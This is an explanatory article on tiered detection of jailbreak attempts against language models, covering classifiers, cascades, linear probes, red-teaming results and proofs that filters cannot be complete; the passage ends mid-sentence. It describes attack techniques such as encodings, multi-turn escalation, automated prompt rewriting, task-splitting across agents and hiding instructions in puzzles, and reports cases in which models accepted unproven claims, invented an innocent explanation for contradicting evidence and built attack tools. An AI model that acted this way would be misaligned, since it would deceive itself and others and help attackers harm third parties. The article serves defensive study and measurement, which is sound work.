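# Catching jailbreak attempts in tiers: automated screening, probing agents and human review

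## What a jailbreak attempt is and how detection is divided into tiers

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a large language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a large and varied corpus. Developers then train them to follow instructions and add safety training, which teaches them to refuse or safely handle harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Safety training handles plainly worded requests fairly well, but people who disguise a request or give a respectable reason for it often still get an answer. The companies that run these models therefore also use checks outside the model to detect these attempts.

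Detection is divided into tiers because examining every conversation closely would cost too much. An automated detector can score each message for a tiny fraction of a cent, but it makes many mistakes. Human reviewers can weigh context and motive but can't read millions of conversations, so stronger models and AI agents (models that carry out a task in several steps, often with tools) first examine the messages the detector flagged.

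### Why safety training can be bypassed

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, who proposed two causes in *Jailbroken* (2023). One is *competing objectives*: a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other aims. The other is *mismatched generalization*: pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learnt to refuse it in that form. They tested about 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. For each of 32 harmful requests from the developers' own tests, at least one method worked on each model.

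Those models are several generations old, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one but notes that researchers do not yet understand well why particular safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea of mismatched generalization, proposing that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination. Newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably, but according to *SoK* (2026), a survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues, that reliability does not carry over to disguised requests. The survey's own experiments used two small open models, so they provide little evidence about the largest commercial ones.

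Wei and colleagues also argued that a filter weaker than the model it guards may miss an attack that the model understands, since the filter cannot flag a message it cannot decode. This is a good argument for putting something stronger after the lightweight detector, but measurements only partly support it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 19 detectors on jailbreak attempts. Large general-purpose models typically caught more than small dedicated detectors on three of four test sets. Within a model family, however, the newer or larger model rarely caught more attacks; mostly it raised fewer false alarms.

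### Attempts, successes and prompt injections

Wei and colleagues describe a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt *P′* to get an answer to a prompt *P* that the model would refuse. A *jailbreak attempt* is any prompt or conversation meant to get past safety training or the safeguards around a model, whether or not it works. A *successful jailbreak* is an attempt that gets a reply of real use for the harmful purpose.

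Many attempts end in neither a refusal nor a successful jailbreak. A reply may agree eagerly but contain nothing harmful, and a single automated judge tends to count such replies as successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) therefore counts a jailbreak only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rate the reply as genuinely harmful. Disguising a request can also make the answer less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% when the questions and answers were disguised in two different ways. The 2023 results of Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success without grading its accuracy, so a stricter standard might have lowered them.

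Waibl and colleagues hold that a screening detector should flag anything that could be dangerous, including attempts that would have failed.

A *universal jailbreak* is one method that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic test for it by asking attackers to find one method that gets detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a weapons project involves many questions, and someone with a bypass for only one has to start again at the next.

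*Prompt injection* overlaps with jailbreaking but is distinct from it. The attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a tool's output. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy and gets the model to do something prohibited. Mao, Cui and colleagues use "jailbreak" more broadly in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). They illustrate the jailbreaking of an agent with a shopping assistant that adds ten bananas to a basket when its user asked for twenty apples, which breaks no safety policy. The narrower definition suits detection better, because the two problems call for different detectors. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the dedicated detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. In the jailbreak tests, it caught 72.7% of attempts and wrongly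 flagged 58.5% of harmless prompts.

### What attackers type

Mia and colleagues list 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. Most change how the request is written (through encodings, rare languages or pictures made of characters), frame it with a fictional role or a claim of authority, hide it among harmless material, or spread it over several turns. Some attackers use another model to generate and refine the wording automatically. Attackers can also plant text in the memory that an agent keeps between sessions, so that the attack takes effect later. Finer taxonomies exist, including one with seven families.

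Real attackers seem to need little of this. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs recovered from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The analysts found no sophisticated encoding. Most often, the attacker claimed to own the target or to have permission. Others called the work a security competition or a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some split a risky job across sessions and files, or wrote a standing authorization into the model's persistent memory so they never had to argue the point again.

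One operator asked for help with mass mailings to tens of millions of addresses, and the model objected, calling the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users of his own site, the model reversed its view and made up an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted this claim. A toolkit named Hephaestus divided an intrusion among more than a dozen agents, giving each a narrow, neutrally worded task and none the overall aim. Cisco Talos found little or no resistance from the models.

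In other cases, models did resist. Several required proof of authorization before testing a company's systems. Another resisted requests from a man who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but only after it had built his basic attack tool. A Spanish-speaking attacker whose requests were refused switched to an uncensored model, where the original provider's detectors could no longer monitor the activity.

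The sample covers only computer crime and only people careless enough to leave their logs exposed, and it lacks the count of failed attempts needed to calculate a success rate. Still, it suggests a problem for detectors. Waibl and colleagues found that dedicated jailbreak detectors react more to a prompt's odd form than to its intent. Every detector wrongly flagged over a quarter of the harmless requests that were wrapped in jailbreak-style prompts. Many of the attackers in the logs had harmful intent but didn't use this wrapping. When they split up the work, no single prompt revealed their intent, and a legitimate security tester could have typed much the same words.

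### The three tiers

**Screening** covers every prompt, or every exchange of prompt and reply. A detector scores each one, and a threshold chosen by the developer determines whether it passes or counts as suspicious. The system either blocks suspicious cases outright or sends them to a more expensive check, which is called escalation. *CT0* (2026), a small model for cybersecurity, takes about 8 milliseconds per request. Waibl and colleagues measured dedicated jailbreak detectors at 0.02 to 0.21 seconds per prompt, and those with a running cost came to between one and seven cents per thousand prompts. Escalation only subjects a harmless user to a second check, so the developer can set the threshold to flag more cases. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the lightweight classifier escalated about 10% of traffic.

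In **closer examination**, a stronger model, or a *probing agent*, takes each of those suspicious cases, works out what the prompt is really asking for and decides whether the suspicion holds. Cases that it clears go no further, while the others are blocked, recorded for later review, or both. When Waibl and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a detector, it took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about a dollar per thousand prompts. At those rates, an agent that makes twenty such calls in a row would take 25 seconds and cost two cents, which is affordable for a small share of traffic but hardly for all of it.

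**Human review** receives the cases that the automated tiers rank highest, preferably with the reasons for the ranking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude writes a short assessment after each of its own replies, giving the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that Anthropic groups these flags by customer every night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. Staff then decide whether the misuse is real and what to do about the account. Their findings can also be used to update the detectors. Human review is much more expensive than the automated tiers. Assuming a reviewer earns $40 an hour and spends five minutes on a transcript, one case costs about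 $3.30, roughly three thousand times as much as one call to GPT-5.2.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review that moved from automated screening to human reading. An internal setting had disabled both blocking and logging, so Anthropic later ran a model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human message from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming, meaning attacks made to find weaknesses. Staff read the 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The model had flagged all of these transcripts, so reading them could not show what it had missed.

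### Live traffic and testing before release

Developers use these tiers in two settings. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes evaluations before a model's launch and automated classifiers combined with human review once the public has access. In live traffic, nearly all messages are harmless, users are waiting for a reply, and the outcome is an action against a message or an account. Testing uses almost only attack prompts, with no users waiting, to produce a list of weaknesses to repair. People or agents create the attacks, a judge (a model or classifier that decides whether a reply means the attack succeeded) sorts the results, and people confirm the serious ones.

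The important measure in testing is how much effort each bypass takes. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an older set of safeguards, attackers found four methods that got the model to answer all eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours per method. Against a newer classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, they found one such method, after 100 hours.

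Probing agents are used both in live traffic and in testing. In live traffic, they examine suspicious prompts. For example, *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) presents a procedure that undoes disguises, checks the text in pieces and then combines the evidence. In testing, they search for new bypasses by attacking the developer's own model and safeguards.

A *linear probe* is a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability of harm. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to a probing agent and sends no prompts. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe for screening because the model has already computed the activations, so reading them adds almost no computation.

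### Detection rates and attack success rates

Suppose that a detector screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are real jailbreak attempts. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real attempts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all prompts that are real attempts, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of real attempts that the detector flags, here 90 in 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 495 in 9,900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are real attempts, here 90 in 585, or about 15%. Precision drops further as the base rate falls.

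*Attack success rate*, which is not in the table, is the share of attempts that end in a successful jailbreak. Suppose the system blocks every flagged prompt and the model refuses six of the ten attempts that get through. Four of the 100 attempts succeed, so the attack success rate is 4%. Another detector might catch only 80 attempts and miss 20 clumsy ones, all of which the model refuses. The detection rate is then lower, but the attack success rate falls to zero. The detection rate measures only the detector, while the attack success rate also depends on the model behind it and the judge's standard for a harmful reply.

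The unit of counting can differ too. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines the attack success rate over a set *D* of malicious goals:

ASR = (1/|*D*|) · Σ I(*Q_d*)

*Q_d* is the attempt made for goal *d*, and I is 1 if the judge rates it a success and 0 otherwise. Other studies make several attempts per goal and either average over all of them or count a goal as reached if any attempt works, so figures calculated in these different ways can't be compared fairly. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, the best single method succeeded on 84% of the curated requests to Claude v1.3, but the figure was 100% when a request counted as a success if any of 28 methods worked.

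We cannot calculate a detection rate from a fall in attack success either. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), classifiers around a Claude model cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. They must have stopped most of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, but we cannot tell from these figures how many they flagged of the attempts that would have failed anyway.

Attackers also react to being caught. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, using a stronger classifier's verdicts as ground truth. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic tested the same method as a live block, attack success fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can see which wording triggered the block and try another.

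## Classifiers that screen prompts and replies

Some screening detectors are fixed lists of words or patterns. Others are small language models trained to label harmful text, or large general-purpose models instructed to do the same.

### Rules, guard models and prompted models

The simplest detector searches for listed words or patterns. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic filtering and contrast it with semantic filtering, which applies a policy about meaning, such as a ban on replies that explain how to commit a crime. A program can always check whether a text contains a word from a fixed list, but a user can evade the check by misspelling the word, and the check also blocks harmless prompts, such as a historian's question about bombs. An operator could accept only prompts and replies from a pre-approved set, which would close many of these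 gaps but leave little reason to use a language model.

Screening text by its meaning requires a model. *Guard models* are language models, usually small, that developers fine-tune on labelled examples to do this screening. Meta's Llama Guard checks text against a list of hazards such as violence and hate speech, while its Prompt Guard checks for signs of a jailbreak or an injection. Operators can partly choose how strictly a guard model applies its policy. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. In the BELLS-O tests by Waibl and colleagues, the larger version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plainly harmful prompts when "controversial" counted as harmful, and 82.3% when it didn't.

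General models need no extra training, only an instruction. Waibl and colleagues told each one to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. A longer instruction in the style of a content policy lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 93.9% to 86.1% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%, so an operator who switches models has to test the instruction again.

### Reading the prompt, the reply or both

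An *input classifier* screens the prompt before the model answers. Blocking a prompt saves the operator the cost of a reply and ensures the user gets nothing harmful. But the classifier has to predict from the prompt alone whether the exchange will become harmful. It cannot account for whether the model would have refused, and it may fail to decode a disguised request.

An *output classifier* reads the reply, so the attacker's phrasing matters less. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested classifiers on both prompts and replies. One of the attacks they used, CodeChameleon, presents a harmful request as a programming task with encrypted text. When they used it on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts but 85% of the replies, and only 13% of the attempts passed both checks.

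The result was reversed for Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. Llama Guard flagged 95% of the inputs but only 11% of the replies. The judge counted 43% of the attempts as successful, so the output check must have missed most of the harmful replies. Refusals alone can't explain the low rate on replies.

Waibl and colleagues also found that some detectors do much better on replies than on requests. GPT-5.2 flagged 66.6% of requests about self-harm and 95.2% of the replies to them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 38.2% and 89.0%. These replies were openly harmful because an uncensored model had written them, and vaguer replies would probably be harder to catch.

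Some replies can be understood only alongside the prompt. For example, if a user first sets up a code in which cooking terms stand for chemicals, the reply alone looks like a recipe. An *exchange classifier*, the design Cunningham and colleagues adopted in 2026, reads the prompt and reply together. It has more text to process, and it can't act until the reply has begun.

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time also misses a task that a user splits across several, as some of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs did. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware. Each of its functions is ordinary on its own, so a user can request them separately and then assemble the program.

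### How Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the steps for building an input classifier and an output classifier. The first step was to write a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. Without the allowed list, the classifier would tend to treat the whole subject as dangerous. To cover a new danger, the developers rewrite the lists and repeat the remaining steps.

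The researchers then used a "helpful-only" model, which has no training in refusing harmful requests, to turn the lists into training examples. It wrote requests in every category and both harmful and harmless replies, and a second model removed any refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known jailbreak techniques to them. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. Finally, they added harmless text from contractors, and used no customer conversations for this.

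Both classifiers were themselves Claude models, which the researchers fine-tuned on this material. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and gives a verdict. The output classifier has a harder job, because users watch the reply appear as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimizes this loss:

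L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*_T′), summed over T′ = 1, …, T

T is the length of the reply in tokens, and *y* is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. *p*_T′ is the classifier's estimate after the first T′ tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. Since the sum includes every position, the classifier's loss is lower if it recognizes a harmful reply early. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and its weight λ sets how strongly training preserves the model's ability to predict text.

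In use, the system stops the reply as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold, and it can't take back text that the user has already read. What counts is therefore the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects each update. The researchers blended the two:

*p*_T′ = (1 − ω) · σ(*z*_T′) + ω · max σ(*z*_τ), with the maximum over τ ≤ T′

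Here *z* is the raw score at a token and σ converts it into a probability. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so training starts with the stable version and ends with the one that matches how the classifier is used.

Finally, the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within set limits on false alarms. The classifiers could raise the system's refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on harmless multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The limit was five percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

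### Red teaming and the cost in refusals

Anthropic tested a prototype against human attackers. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for finding one method that made the guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared their results with an unguarded model's answers. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers were at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's, and could then try once more.

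None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail, though nine had more than six. At full detail, no report had more than five, and no participant reached more than six across all their reports. Many of the better results came from very long replies that earned points from the grader but had little practical use. One report seemed to be a complete success until Anthropic found a software error that had let the system release up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

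This was a serious test because the attackers could adapt to what they saw. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial service. Anthropic then built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a much longer list of allowed content. These reduced attack success from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. At that rate, a million conversations would include 3,800 extra refusals, a disproportionate share of them for chemistry questions.

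The smaller classifiers covered only chemical weapons and were tested against automated attacks, not people. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's full set of weapons topics, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. So the system that resisted human attackers was not the one with low overhead. The attackers found no universal jailbreak in this one programme, but one may still have existed.

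The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer to about 16% of them, and one with safety training to about 14%. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% figure was probably so low because participants had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to disguise them.

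### Detection rates on harmful prompts and disguised ones

BELLS-O separates the task of recognizing a harmful request in plain words from that of recognizing one in disguise. The plain set has 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The jailbreak sets have 19,049 prompts, including 1,945 harmless requests, most of which use the same disguises as the harmful ones. The table shows selected results from Waibl and colleagues.

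| Detector | Type | Plain: detection | Plain: false positives | Disguised: detection | Disguised: false positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 89.6% | 20.3% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
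| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 74.0% | 0.0% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | General model | 90.4% | 0.1% | 68.2% | 6.1% |

On plain requests, the best guard models match the best general models, and guard models typically run about five times faster, so there is little reason to pay for a large general model here. However, guard models vary widely in quality, and one, ShieldGemma-2B, caught only 18.3%.

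The zeros in the table come from only 300 harmless prompts, so they are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, if one prompt in a hundred were a real attempt, even Qwen3Guard would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

General models are the better choice for disguised requests. The false-positive rates in that column are higher than an operator would see in live traffic, where few harmless users disguise their requests. They also depend heavily on the disguise. GPT-5.2 flagged 48% of harmless requests inside structured formats such as JSON or XML, some of which included mock policy text, and 19% of those in role-play and similar scenarios. It flagged at most 1% for every other disguise.

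Nearly all of the 19 detectors failed on requests drawn as pictures made of characters. The median detection rate was 11.6%, and only two detectors caught more than half. Those two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless pictures, so they were reacting to the drawing rather than the request. Missed requests help an attacker only if the target model can read the picture.

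Waibl and colleagues also found 30 blind spots, where a detector did at least 20 points worse on a subject than its own average. OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1% of harmful prompts overall but 38.0% of those about scams and other manipulation. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% overall and 64.4% of hate speech. The average catch rate across all detectors was lowest for academic cheating, plagiarism and spam, at 65.7%, and was about 90% for weapons of mass destruction. Each category has only about 100 prompts, so the figure for a single category can be off by about nine points. An operator worried about fraud, for example, would still learn more from these figures than from the overall ranking.

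Xin and colleagues used harder harmless prompts. They paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request to build a bomb with one for a history of bomb technology. When the requests were undisguised, Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%, and the OpenAI moderation service caught 77% and wrongly flagged 5%. Prompt Guard flagged every request.

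Xin and colleagues then ran ten published attacks against seven models and checked both the prompts and the replies. One of these attacks, TAP, uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt. Without a filter, TAP succeeded on 98% of the requests to Mistral-7B, but only 28% of the attempts passed OpenAI's filter, 8% passed Llama Guard and 1% passed o3. They conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and that earlier studies overstated the danger by attacking models without filters. A detector that flags everything makes the first claim trivially true, but the results for o3 and Llama Guard also support it.

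Llama Guard's 96% here and Llama Guard 4's 70.4% in BELLS-O depend on the version and the prompts tested, which differed between the two studies. Xin and colleagues used well-known public test sets, whose contents may have been included in guard models' training data, while Waibl and colleagues wrote many of their prompts themselves.

### GPT-5 on conversations of several turns

BELLS-O includes no multi-turn attacks. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and collected 1,364 conversations with about three attacking prompts each. They sorted the techniques into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation (claiming special access), cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. Data poisoning here means filling the conversation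 with false premises, bad examples or gradually worsening requests, though the term usually refers to corrupting a model's training data. It succeeded in 17.2% of the conversations that used it, the highest rate, while obfuscation had the lowest at 9.4%.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which the attack had worked and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of the attempts. With the taxonomy in its instructions, it recognized 78.0%, catching 13 it had missed without the taxonomy and missing two it had caught. It missed 18 attempts in both tests.

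A difference of 13 to two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test included no harmless conversations, so it can't show whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 recognize attacks or only made it more likely to flag any conversation. The students' tasks also included getting the model to state falsehoods or show bias, and such requests can look innocent. The largest gain, 29.4 points, came on the conversations meant to produce falsehoods. Longer instructions don't always help. When Waibl and colleagues added a list of harm categories to a policy-style instruction, three of the four models they tried did worse than with the one-line version.

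### Attackers who adapt

Benchmark attacks are written without feedback from the detector, whereas a real attacker who is blocked tries something else. Xin and colleagues measured the difference by running TAP, an automated attack that rewrites prompts, against Mistral-7B with OpenAI's filter. In the standard version, TAP stops rewriting once a judge model rates the reply as fully harmful, and 28.4% of the attacks then got past the filter. In the adaptive version, it continued until the reply satisfied the judge and also passed the filter, and 88.3% succeeded. Without any filter, 97.6% succeeded.

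Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters increase the effort of jailbreaking, even for attackers who plan for them. But the average number of rounds rose only from 2.03 to 3.42, and the extra rewriting is automatic and takes very little effort. The experiment used one of the weaker filters and let the attacker consult it freely, whereas repeated blocks on a live service may draw attention to the account. Still, a small change to the attack raised the pass rate from 28% to 88% against the same detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

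Test data can inflate a detector's score in other ways. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, far ahead of the others. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious because a Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. When they had another model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores barely changed. The small model had apparently been detecting the related model's writing style.

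Developers can retrain a detector on each new attack, but this helps only until attackers find another. The Anthropic programme is more informative than a fixed benchmark because its participants could change their approach when the classifiers blocked them.

### What filtering cannot guarantee

Glukhov and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem that no filter could ever be complete. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can recognize all malware by what it does. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but virus scanners face much the same difficulty in practice.

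Their second argument does cover replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can decode it. Suppose that a filter allows some replies and forbids others. For any allowed reply *x*, some encoding turns a forbidden reply *y* into *x*. The filter can't detect which encoding the user has in mind, so *x* could be an encoded *y* and has to be forbidden. Since *x* could be any allowed reply, a filter that must never let forbidden content through has to block every reply.

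Tests by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that real models fall short of the first assumption, since they answered science questions less accurately when the questions were disguised. An exchange classifier may also find a description of the encoding in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues answer that the description can be a program, which the filter might have to run to learn what it does.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long sequence of computing steps to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt by using it to determine a text generator's random choices between plausible words. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction,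 but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, and it has no efficient way to tell this prompt from a harmless one.

This result formalizes the worry that a filter can't flag what it can't decode. It holds if time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers commonly assume, and if the filter is significantly faster than the model, which is true of any detector that uses little compute. It also requires a model built to look for such puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

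They prove a similar result for replies, where the filter fails even if it runs for longer than the model. This result requires another strong assumption, that neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the standard that decides which replies are harmful. The assumption is less plausible for a bomb recipe, whose harm a reader can usually judge from the text, than for something like a long business plan whose damage would appear only after someone had carried it out.

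Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that treat the model as a closed box. Their proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but they don't estimate how many attempts a filter will catch on an actual service. Measured rates show that filters can catch a large share.

Glukhov and colleagues themselves point out that computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution, through measures such as access controls and user monitoring. An imperfect filter can still greatly reduce an attacker's chance of completing a project with many steps. Sharma and colleagues show this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly what their most successful participant achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or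 about 0.6%. That calculation allows one try per step. With unlimited retries the attacker would eventually get through, so the filter's protection depends heavily on whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

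## Passing suspicious exchanges from a cheap detector to a stronger one

The prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused too much ordinary traffic, and the smaller classifiers that followed took a lot of compute to run. Both problems arise partly because the same classifiers read all the traffic and decide what to block, so they need to be accurate while using little compute. In a cascade, a cheap detector scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger detector, which decides whether to block them.

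### Why the first stage can raise many false alarms

Suppose a service handles a million harmless exchanges a day and its cheap detector flags 10% of them. If the detector blocked everything it flagged, 100,000 harmless exchanges would end in a refusal. A cascade sends those exchanges to a stronger detector instead. If that detector wrongly flags 1% of them, 1,000 end in a refusal, and the other users notice a short delay at most. The 1% is probably optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like attacks, so the stronger detector will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic.

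In the simplest cascade, the system blocks only what both detectors flag. Adding a first stage therefore can't block anything that the stronger detector would have allowed by itself. It can miss attempts that the stronger detector would have caught, because an exchange that the first stage clears never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 98% of attempts and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 88%.

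Developers set the first threshold low so that the cheap detector misses few attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers, they chose a first threshold that caught the vast majority of attacks in the company's red-teaming data. They set the second threshold so that the stronger classifier, on its own, would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

### What a cascade costs

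The first stage runs on everything and the second on a fraction *p* of the traffic, so the average cost per exchange is

cost = *c*₁ + *p* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the prices of running each stage once. In the two-stage version, the second stage was a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The first stage was an internal model about a third of that size and price, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43.

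The first stage makes up 77% of that total. Halving its price would save 38%, while halving the share of escalated traffic would save only about 12%. Once a cascade works, the best way to make it cheaper is therefore to find a cheaper first stage.

The two-stage version cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier that preceded it, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the newer second-stage classifier was itself about three times cheaper because of a newer model and more efficient software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 predicted above.

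### How the linear probe works

For a cheaper first stage, the researchers turned to a linear probe. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of activations. The probe joins the lists from all the layers into one long list ψ_t, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

*z_t* = W · ψ_t + *b*

W is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The score *z_t* can be any number, and the function σ turns it into a probability of harm. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, a large positive score to nearly 100%, and a large negative score to nearly 0%.

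Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on a version of Google's Gemma model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A score based on one token is unreliable, and a single odd word could stop a harmless reply. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

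z̄_*t* = (*z_t* + *z_t*₋₁ + … + *z_t*₋₁₅) / 16

A short spike now has little effect on the average, but a long run of high-scoring tokens still raises it. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average, blending each new score with the previous average, so it needs to store only one number.

The remaining difficulty is that each training exchange has a single label, *y*, which marks the whole text as harmful or harmless, but a probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it has to classify incomplete text. Two exchanges might open with the same paragraph about laboratory equipment, after which only one explains how to make a toxin. The shared paragraph would be labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. If every token counted equally in training, training would push the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50% probability of harm.

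The solution is a loss that gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

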